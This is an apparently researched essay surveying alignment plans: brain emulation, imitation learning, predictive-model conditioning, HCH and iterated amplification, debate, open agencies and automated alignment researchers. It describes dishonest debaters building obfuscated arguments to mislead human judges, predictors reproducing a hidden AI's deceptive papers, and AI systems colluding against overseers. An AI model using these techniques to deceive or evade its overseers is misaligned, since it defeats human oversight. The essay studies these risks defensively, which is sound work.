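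Simulations of the fly have come further. Shiu and colleagues (2024) applied one simple rule to more than 125,000 neurons in the fly's wiring map, and the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. Other groups used training to fill gaps in their knowledge. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) set unknown values in a fly model by training it to perform a task, while Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to match the behaviour of real flies. The gaps are much larger for humans. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recordings of individual cells across a human brain will probably never be available.

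Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all. They add that AI could speed up the work by automating parts of it. This would help neuroscience, but not a plan that needs emulations before anyone builds a superintelligence, because if brain emulation has to wait for AI systems capable enough to do the research, it will probably arrive after the systems it was supposed to make safe.

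### Could emulation research do harm?

Some people who fear extinction from AI oppose research on brain emulation because of what researchers would discover before they succeeded. They don't object to the emulations themselves, since a team of trusted uploads (emulated people), running at high speed, might stop others from building dangerous AI and work out what to do next.

Researchers would be able to emulate parts of a brain, such as a patch of cortex or the way neurons learn, before they could emulate a whole person. A partial emulation would have none of the person's character, but it could show AI developers a better way to build a learning system. If the project then stalled, as long and difficult projects often do, the world would have more capable AI and no trustworthy upload. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, is already collecting brain data in the hope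 of finding the brain's core algorithm.

Training makes this problem worse. When developers don't know how part of the brain works, they can train a network to do the same job, as the fly researchers did. That may make the emulation more capable without making it more human. It might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules increasingly determine its behavior.

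One possible answer is for a single well-funded project to do all the work in secret, but so many people seem unlikely to keep such valuable secrets for so many years. The project might instead copy a brain without extracting any general principles from it, but a method that can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece first, and AI developers could train that piece. It would be safer to reproduce only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slow changes behind learning, but the resulting upload could not form new memories, so it would be of little use as a researcher.

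In 2023 the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, is good for AI safety. Mapping is easier to defend than brain emulation research as a whole because it can be done without uncovering how the brain learns.

The case against emulation research depends on AI developers still having something to learn from brains. Supporters of this argument don't claim that AI developers have borrowed much from neuroscience so far, and they attribute this to how little neuroscientists have discovered. If ordinary methods reach human-level AI first, partial emulations will add little danger, but complete ones will come too late to help. So the objection matters most if emulation research moves fast enough to be worth doing.

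### Learning to imitate a person

A cheaper way to copy someone is imitation learning, in which she acts as the demonstrator and a program learns from what she does.

An imitation learner's small mistakes can add up. A self-driving program that drifts slightly towards the edge of the road soon reaches a position the demonstrator was never in, so it has no example to follow and may drift further. Most theoretical work deals with this by assuming the program can start again after a failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes that assumption. Its learner requests help from the demonstrator when its leading hypotheses about her conflict.

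The learner begins with a list of hypotheses, each with a starting weight. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of every action after every possible history. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the action best.

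The learner then makes a shortlist by going through the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest, keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those before it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value lengthens the shortlist and makes the learner more cautious.

For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the shortlist gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator would brake and 30% that she would not, and another gives 60% and 40%. The lowest figures are 60% for braking and 30% for not braking, which leaves 10%. The learner brakes with probability 60%, drives on with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 10%. In symbols, the probability θ of asking after a history h is

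θ(h) = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | h),

where the sum covers every action a and the minimum covers every hypothesis π on the shortlist. If the hypotheses all agree, θ is zero. If they disagree completely, it is one.

The main safety theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is on the learner's original list, with some starting weight w above zero. Cohen and colleagues call this realizability.
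- The designer has set α below w.
- The world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, its terms must become small, so the learner asks for help less and less often, though it may never stop. They also prove that the true policy stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

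Now take any bad event B within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. When the learner is running, the probability that B happens while the true policy has stayed on the shortlist is at most

t²s / [27(log r − log log(1 + r))³], where r³ = t²s/(27p).

As p approaches zero, r grows and the expression approaches zero. So a disaster that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under her imitator. The theorem sets no limit on how bad the disaster might be.

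The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for realistic risks, because p must be extremely small. Suppose there are two actions, w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, so that the true policy stays on the shortlist with a probability of at least 99%. Then s is about 504 billion, and the learner could ask for help at every one of its first 504 billion steps without exceeding the limit on questions. Even over only 1,000 steps, the bound on disasters drops below 100% only when p is less than one divided by a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

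Cohen and colleagues admit that this dependence on α and w is disappointing, and they don't know whether a better proof could reduce it. They suggest letting the learner watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which would usually raise the weight of the true policy quickly.

In their example, the learner does much better than the theorem requires. An imagined travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if her recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner has about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. In 20 runs, each with roughly 12,300 recommendations, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, or 4% of the time, and no client left. But the travel agent's tastes were represented by just twelve numbers, each with three possible values, and the true combination was always on the learner's list.

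A real person is far more complicated. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, because any computer model of a demonstrator will differ from her in some way. The demonstrator also has to stay available to answer the learner's questions. A learner that worked a hundred times faster than a person would spend much of its time waiting for her, especially in alignment research, where almost every important situation is new.

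### Asking a model what a researcher would write

Language models have already learned to imitate millions of writers. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using a powerful model to predict the most useful text that people might produce, such as a paper by human alignment researchers. They assume the model is a pure predictor with an internal picture of the world. Given the start of a document, the model infers what kind of world would contain that document and predicts how the text continues. They call this conditioning, because the prompt acts as evidence about the world.

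A language model's output can depend on the supposed author of the text. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution but didn't contain one. They acknowledge that a prediction of a paper claiming to solve alignment may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

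Asking for a paper from 2050, when the field should know more, could improve on this, but a model trained only on past text may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. Hubinger and colleagues asked an OpenAI model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same ones with earlier dates. The results were inconsistent, however. The model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it when dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its date and web address, or training the model on text in date order, so that it learns to make real predictions about the future.

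Real predictions of future papers bring a more serious danger. By 2050 an AI might write most alignment papers, and its goals might be bad. A model that accurately predicted one of these papers would reproduce whatever the AI had put in it, including any deception. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals of its own and only human-level ability. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and nobody should trust such a person either.

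The danger remains even if someone asks for a paper from today, because a human author becomes less plausible as the requested work becomes more impressive. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to people solving alignment this year, and a one-in-100,000 chance to a hidden AI publishing a convincing fake. Given a paper that appears to contain a solution, the fake is then ten times as likely as a real solution.

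Hubinger and colleagues would therefore try to have the model predict people working in a world without advanced AI. Developers could also remove training text that makes human success look implausible, although the model might then learn to predict the filtering. Adding more evidence to the prompt, such as digitally signed endorsements from known researchers, would help rule out that the text is a joke or a story. It would be less useful for ruling out that a clever AI wrote the text, because the AI might have fooled the researchers too.

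Chain of thought has the same problem. If the model is a predictor, each step of its written reasoning is a prediction of what some reasoner would write next, so developers have to know that the reasoner it is predicting is trustworthy.

Hubinger and colleagues still considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, but they were unsure whether models remain predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so the proposal fits the leading models of 2026 less well than it fit GPT-3.5.

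### Uploading without a scanner

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* combines the aims of brain emulation with the methods of imitation learning. It begins with a thought experiment in which someone scans her own brain and runs it on a faster computer. The copy would be more capable than she is and would share nearly all her goals, so a more intelligent agent can, in principle, be aligned with a less intelligent one.

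The essay makes the modest claim that a typical upload would care at least a little about the original person, enough to protect her if it became all-powerful. It also makes the bolder claim that nothing else would work in practice, because an AI that served a person's wishes across an enormous range of situations would need a model of her so detailed that it amounted to an emulation. The support for this bolder claim is thin. The essay argues for it partly on the grounds that there is no other convincing plan, but people may not have found one yet.

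Without a brain scanner, the emulation has to be learned. The essay considers an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a system that predicts people to an alien actress. Predicting Alice well is generally harder than behaving like her, because a predictor has to assign accurate probabilities to everything she might do, while an imitator only has to do one of those things. Training a network to predict Alice might therefore produce a mind cleverer than Alice that works out what she would do and does it. Like an actress, it could play Alice perfectly in training and still behave differently from her in a new situation.

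The proposed remedy is to make Alice easier to predict by giving the learner recordings of her brain activity. Predicting a deterministic agent is no harder than simulating it, and the recordings would remove much of the uncertainty about what Alice will do. At first, the learner could read off a decision she had already made. Developers would then supply recordings from further and further before the decision, so that the learner had to reproduce more of her thinking. They would also train a new network from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that if the imitation failed, the resulting system would be less likely to start out much smarter than Alice.

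According to the essay, the biggest obstacle is keeping the rest of the world out of the model. If Alice reads the news during training, a learner that has to predict both the news and her reaction will model more than Alice. She would need a very carefully controlled environment, and nobody knows how hard that would be to arrange. The scheme also depends on a better theory than we now have of how neural networks behave in situations unlike their training.

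### Copied people may want terrible things

Even a perfect copy of a person would only have that person's goals. *3. Uploading* argues that uploads are not aligned with humans, or with each other, because humans are not aligned with each other.

One reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to build communities where nobody could disagree with them. A faithful copy of any of these people could be disastrous if it had enough power. The author replied that developers should copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority could enforce rules together as people do now.

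This works in ordinary societies partly because no one is vastly more capable than everyone else. Another reader pointed out that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and uploading would allow larger differences than ever. A single upload with most of the world's computing power would have little to fear from a decent majority. Choosing the first uploads carefully would help, but people who did not share those uploads' views might reasonably object to the choice.

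A good person's values may also change after uploading. At a hundred times human speed, an upload would live through ten years in about five weeks. The author answered that people usually approve of how their values have changed. A reader replied that this is mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by the values they have now. Safety depends on whether the original person, and everyone else, would approve of the values the upload ends up with. Years of good behaviour by someone with ordinary powers are only limited evidence about that.

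### The moral status of emulated workers

A copy that reproduces a person's mind closely enough to be trustworthy may also be able to suffer. Bradley and Saad explore this by imagining Emma, an emulation that the company OpenMind builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma's mind becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error.

OpenMind then has to make sure Emma is safe. Its engineers put her in staged situations and let her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice they don't like, they erase her memory and alter her mind. They train her out of unwanted thoughts by repeatedly linking them with fear and stress. For office work, they reset her so that she thinks she has just returned from a holiday. She can hand parts of a problem to copies of herself that exist only long enough to solve them. She undergoes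 about ten million subjective years of this treatment before her first limited release, and some ten billion years of testing with many copies before the full one.

Bradley and Saad find ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice. Several of these are close to standard safety measures. For example, to find out how Emma behaves when she believes no one is watching, OpenMind has to deceive her about being watched.

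OpenMind might try to compensate Emma with a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that this doesn't undo a wrong, and that making a later copy happy doesn't compensate one that the engineers deleted. The company might instead design Emma to enjoy her work and consent to everything. But it can only shape her values through a long training process, so she can't consent to it before it begins. OpenMind could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations even worse, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they were using to justify their actions.

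This argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the probability that she has moral interests like a person's below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing would be, in expectation, as bad as 100 million years of such treatment for a being that certainly has those interests. They extend the argument to advanced successors of today's language models, whose moral status is less clear but whose safety measures would be similar.

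A copy of one trusted person, which Emma is not, might avoid some of these wrongs. A volunteer could agree to the work before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. If the copying were reliable, developers would not need to reshape values that were already good. But the copy might still change its mind, and treating it as a person would mean letting it stop, even in the middle of urgent safety research. Developers would also have to make many failed copies before the first good one, and some of the failures might be confused minds in distress. If nobody could be sure that the final copy was faithful, its makers would have strong reasons to confine it, watch it and deceive it in tests, much as OpenMind does with Emma.

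## Combining many human-sized steps into one stronger system

A faithful copy of a researcher might think faster than she does, and there might be thousands of copies, but a problem that is too hard for her is also too hard for each copy. Supporters of decomposition hope to get past this limit by splitting the problem into small steps and sharing them among the copies.

Organisations already work this way, as when a company of engineers designs an airliner that none of them could design alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) argues that copies of an AI model would be easier to organise than employees. Developers would train the copies only to solve the problem in front of them, so there should be no office politics. The copies can also take turns when one part of a job has to wait for another, whereas most of a human team would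 be idle.

Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person could have separate copies estimate the cost of each design, look for risks, and work out which neighbourhoods each one serves badly. She would then weigh the answers, which involves value judgements such as how much disruption from building work is acceptable. A model that learned from her decisions would learn those values along with the skill.

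The main safety argument for decomposition is that if a person could do and check every step, nobody has to trust a mind much stronger than their own.

### Humans consulting HCH

The researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of this idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He starts with a person who has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would. The machine would save her time but tell her nothing she couldn't have worked out herself. He then supposes that the person it imitates has the same machine, as does the person whom that machine imitates, and so on forever. Christiano gave this recursive arrangement a recursive name, HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH".

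He thought HCH was the best precise model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also called it pretty problematic.

The arrangement gets large very quickly. If each person may ask ten sub-questions and the tree stops five levels below the top, the number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111.

If each consultation takes an hour, the tree adds up to about 56 working years of thinking. If everyone on the same level works at once, it finishes in about six hours. Yet nobody works for more than an hour, and the person at the top reads only ten short answers.

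Without a fixed depth, many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them weird, as a commenter on Christiano's post noted. For example, if the person tends to pass hard questions to the machine unchanged and repeat its reply, any answer to those questions fits the definition, because each copy repeats the one below. Limiting the depth solves this, since the people at the bottom have to answer without help.

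### Iterated amplification

Nobody can employ 111,111 copies of one person, so Christiano and others proposed a way to train a model to approximate the tree. In iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of a model, X, and X learns from the answers they produce together:

1. The person splits a question into sub-questions and gives each one to a copy of X.
2. She reads the replies and uses them to answer the original question.
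3. Developers train X to give her answer directly.
4. The improved X becomes her assistant, and the process repeats.

X begins by answering at random, so at first it can learn only what the person can answer without help. She can then hand the easy parts of a question to X, which lets her answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. For the process to continue, the person working with X only has to be a little better than X alone.

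If training were perfect, six rounds with ten sub-questions each would produce a model that gave the same answer as the whole tree of 111,111 consultations. But X always falls a little short of the answers it learns to imitate, and its mistakes get into the next round's training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and her assistants also inspect X during training. This overseer gets stronger along with the model.

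Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing tasks. In one of them, the model X can look up where a particular shuffle sends each of 64 items, and must predict where an item will be after, for example, 40 shuffles. This question can be split into finding where the item is after 20 shuffles and then finding where 20 more would take it from there. X learned to answer questions about multiple shuffles by training on answers assembled from its own earlier ones, without being given the correct answers.

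X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If this held for real work, people could teach a model a very difficult task by showing it far fewer examples, each of an easy step.

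However, no person took part. A short program split all the tasks, which the researchers chose because a program could split them. The results show that the loop can start from nothing and remain stable but, as Christiano and colleagues say, not whether people can break up interesting problems.

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied this human side in the same period through experiments in which each participant worked on a small part of a problem without seeing the rest. The experiments were exploratory and did not show that people working this way can match an expert who sees the whole problem.

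### How errors add up

A long chain of steps can easily fail even when each step is reliable. If 100 steps must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chain works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Voting can fix this. Suppose three copies attempt each step and the system uses the majority answer. A step fails only if at least two copies get it wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if their errors are independent. All 100 steps then succeed about 97% of the time.

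Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, though, like the two CoEms approving payments at the bank. The table shows how much this matters for a chain of 100 steps, when each copy is still right 99% of the time:

| Method | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 37% |
| Majority of three, errors independent | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of errors shared by all copies | 60% |
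| Majority of three, all errors shared | 37% |

Adding voters hardly helps when they make the same errors. In the third case, even a million copies per step would raise the figure only from 60% to 61%, because they would fail together on one step in 200.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If 40% of copies find the right answer to a hard question and the other 60% make the same tempting mistake, a large enough vote will almost always produce that mistake.

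### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive test of this approach so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models of 2025 could write out the whole solution for five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

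In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, using a separate call for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the new position, from which the next call started.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), then the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

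pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model's short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000. At that rate, a system that always took the first answer would have essentially no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting.

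The steps have to be small. If each call had to produce a long run of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of it, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried to reduce shared errors. They found that answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. They therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them.

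The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In an earlier check, the model was run twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and never got the same move wrong both times. But shared errors did appear in the full run. When the researchers analysed the first two votes without discarding suspicious answers, both were wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The steps in this task were nearly identical, and a more varied task could easily produce worse surprises.

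The experiment is strong evidence that a small, unreliable model can do very long tasks reliably, if someone can divide them into steps that it usually gets right. This matters for alignment research, which includes a lot of long, tedious work, such as checking a formal proof line by line or applying the same test to thousands of a model's answers.

The result is much weaker evidence about open-ended research. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to come up with one, and they tested only execution. Every prompt included the strategy. Each move had one correct answer, so the system could compare votes exactly. The researchers already knew the puzzle's solution, which a few lines of ordinary code could also have found, so they could measure the error rate in advance.

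Research lacks these conveniences. Two good scientists may propose different experiments, and counting votes won't settle which is better. New ideas also tend to start as minority opinions. If 40% of copies have the correct idea and the rest share the same wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the correct idea's chance of being chosen from 40% to 23%.

Meyerson and colleagues have started to extend the method to planning. Some model calls generate ways to divide a problem, and others vote on these options before any part of the problem is solved. The researchers report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to divide up multiplication for centuries.

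### Work that may not divide

Some work may not divide into human-sized steps. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a subject notices that an approach looks hopeless before she can say why. In a tree where everyone works for an hour, nobody would have time to develop this kind of judgement. They could pass each other notes, but notes short enough to absorb in an hour couldn't convey ten years of experience.

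Some support for this worry comes from researchers who hoped decomposition would work. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust her concepts because they have worked many times before, which is a good reason even though it doesn't reduce to a chain of logic.

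A possible reply is that splitting a task into steps can be very inefficient and still work. Iterated amplification needs each round to improve only slightly on the last, and the model might develop expert intuition during training even if no single person in the process has it. This may well happen, but people can't check an intuition that the model developed for itself, so relying on it would preserve the system's ability at the expense of some safety.

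Meyerson and colleagues instead reply that every computation already breaks down into tiny operations on a chip. They hope that most problems can also be divided at some intermediate level, into steps coarse enough to express in language but fine enough to stay simple. That is possible, but chip operations mean nothing to a human reader, so their existence doesn't make readable steps any more likely. Whether such a division exists is still an open question, and the answer probably varies between research problems.

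### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Even when a problem can be split into parts, someone has to decide whether to trust the combined answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced one proposed method, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Debate can use decomposition to make the judge's task easier. Suppose one system has written a large program and the other claims it has a bug. They narrow their disagreement to one function, then to one line, and finally to which version of a software library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the program.

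Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix several problems, including evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. They could not fix one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has none can pick a number X and claim that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater splits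 each range again. Almost every small range the judge could examine contains no factors.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this case would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, about things like floating icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

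They also gave a general recipe in which the dishonest debater asserts a series of relevant claims, each of which is probably true if her answer is right but has only about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If her answer is wrong and the chances are independent, the probability that ten such claims are all true is about one in 1,000. She has therefore almost certainly made some false claims that help her case, but she doesn't know which ones they are, so questioning her won't reveal them.

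Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the steps in one honest argument about physics and already had about 30. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure about a single small step to favour the honest side, which requires more certainty than most people can manage.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. The person at the top of the tree sees ten reasonable answers, each based on ten more, and a random check of any step will probably find nothing wrong. Training could produce this result just by rewarding answers that look right to people, even if no one in the tree is lying.

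Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument of this kind only if it is small enough that a search would find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change the conclusion. They thought many important decisions would not have arguments that meet either condition.

### A debate about probabilities

One way to avoid hidden flaws is to write everything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that an honest system can win with a reasonable amount of computation. But the debaters have to produce the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which takes up much of the time that splitting the task was meant to save.

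The same researchers then found a way to keep splitting claims into smaller ones. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The prover earns points only by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong.

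The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points when the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain from this obfuscated argument is zero, and saying that 90% is too high does no better.

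Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can do this for dishonest arguments in general. However, an honest prover can win only if her argument is stable. Stability with factor ρ means that if each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

Their example of a stable argument is the case for a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step invalidates it. The number of debates needed to give a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the depth. At a depth of five, the drug argument needs about 1,000 debates and the proof about 100,000.

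The estimator's work also grows steeply with q, the number of claims in each round. The proof has a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. A practical version would need narrow trees or a better method.

This proof is a small example of how long arguments can go wrong. The first version defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three other researchers found and corrected the mistake, and are co-authors on the July 2026 version.

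Elizabeth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, she wrote that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted one that could also accept good arguments that are long and fragile. She did not think this protocol could handle her original examples. Irving agreed, and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

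This reading seems right. The protocol gives people a safe way to say no, but they can say yes often enough for it to be useful only if enough important questions have stable arguments. Nobody has measured how many do. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent pieces of evidence will always produce a stable argument, but a judge would need some way to know that the pieces are independent. Voting has the same problem with shared errors.

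The people judging the final claims can share errors too. Irving gave the example of AI systems that do safety research, and noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If every judge has this bias, splitting a safety argument into smaller pieces will not remove it.

### Open agencies

An HCH tree is especially prone to shared errors because every part of it imitates the same person. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes building a system from parts that differ. In *The Open Agency Model*, he argues that people should use AI for important tasks through "open agencies", in which people guide the work and separate AI systems make the plans and carry them out, rather than rely on one opaque agent. To build a flood barrier, for example, a city might have several models draft designs and others look for faults, then let officials choose a design and assign parts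 of the job to further models.

Drexler expects this variety to make it much harder for AI systems to conspire against people, just as a large human conspiracy is likely to include someone who defects. Variety should also make voting more useful, since different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Drexler later suggested that language models could play the different roles, but using one model for all of them would remove much of the variety. Even models from different companies may have learned the same errors from similar text.

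Critics of the open agency model argue that weak separate systems couldn't do the hardest work, and that people would still have to align any system strong enough to do it. Drexler replies that he never assumed the parts would be weak, and that even very capable systems would find it hard to collude under the right conditions. His proposal is therefore not strictly a plan for human-level AI. It relies on checks between the parts, while HCH relies on the good sense of the person in each part.

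### Does splitting make a system easier to understand?

People can read what passes between the parts of an open agency or an HCH tree, and Conjecture similarly wanted readable modules. Iterated amplification loses this advantage because it uses the tree only to produce training data. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to solve problems in ways that generally don't follow the steps it was trained on. They regard this as useful, because solving a problem piece by piece is often slow. But the user gets an ordinary neural network that doesn't show how it reached its answers.

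A system that still splits its work when people use it, like the one that solved the Towers of Hanoi, leaves a complete written record, but the steps in it may not reflect what the model really computed. Reading the record also takes a long time. At five minutes per consultation, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read a tree of 111,111 consultations.

Spot checks would be reliable enough for arguments where a few errors don't matter, as with the drug studies, but not for arguments where every step has to be right. If 1% of the steps were bad, someone who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find about ten bad ones. If only one step in the whole tree were bad, she would have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

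Meyerson and colleagues see another safety advantage in very small steps. A model that is given only one step needs little information and little power, so people can restrict and audit it easily, and a small model will often be good enough. But it also can't infer the step's purpose. Similarly, a bank clerk who would refuse to help with a fraud could do so unknowingly if she were only given a column of figures to add up.

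## Training a human-level AI to do alignment research

Some developers would give a model a whole research project instead of one small step. They would train an ordinary language model of about human ability until they trusted it enough for the job, then use it as an automated alignment researcher. It would propose ideas, write code, run experiments and explain the results, as a human colleague does. It wouldn't have to reason like a human or copy any particular person, and nobody would need to understand its internal workings first.

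This plan is the easiest for existing companies to adopt because it doesn't require a new kind of AI. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how* (Clymer, 2025) describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

### A minimal viable product

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued for this plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is still useful to customers. Leike's equivalent is an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought a complete solution to alignment might be too hard for people to find by themselves, but that they might still be able to build a good research assistant.

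Such an assistant could have fairly narrow powers. It wouldn't need access to the open internet or any way to act in the physical world. It wouldn't have to share everything it knew, as long as it was helpful often enough. Alignment research had more promising projects than people to work on them, and an assistant would let organisations get more of it done by buying computing power.

Leike also acknowledged a serious risk that such a system would speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most daily work in experimental alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a system that could do one could probably do the other. He expected developers to automate machine learning research anyway, in which case an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace. That may be too optimistic, since a safety team that discovers how to get good research out of a model could make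 this automation happen sooner.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it with vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence in stages.

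The team first needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge. It planned to have AI systems help with the judging, and to study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious computations inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved.

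OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. The amount was fixed, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the effort's share would fall to 2% of the new total.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that his group had been struggling to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where his team works on the same goal. Nobody had built an automated alignment researcher by then, so the team's end is little evidence of whether the plan is technically sound. But the plan also requires a company to fund safety work for years, and the team's end suggests that a company may not do so.

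### Is a human-level researcher easier to align?

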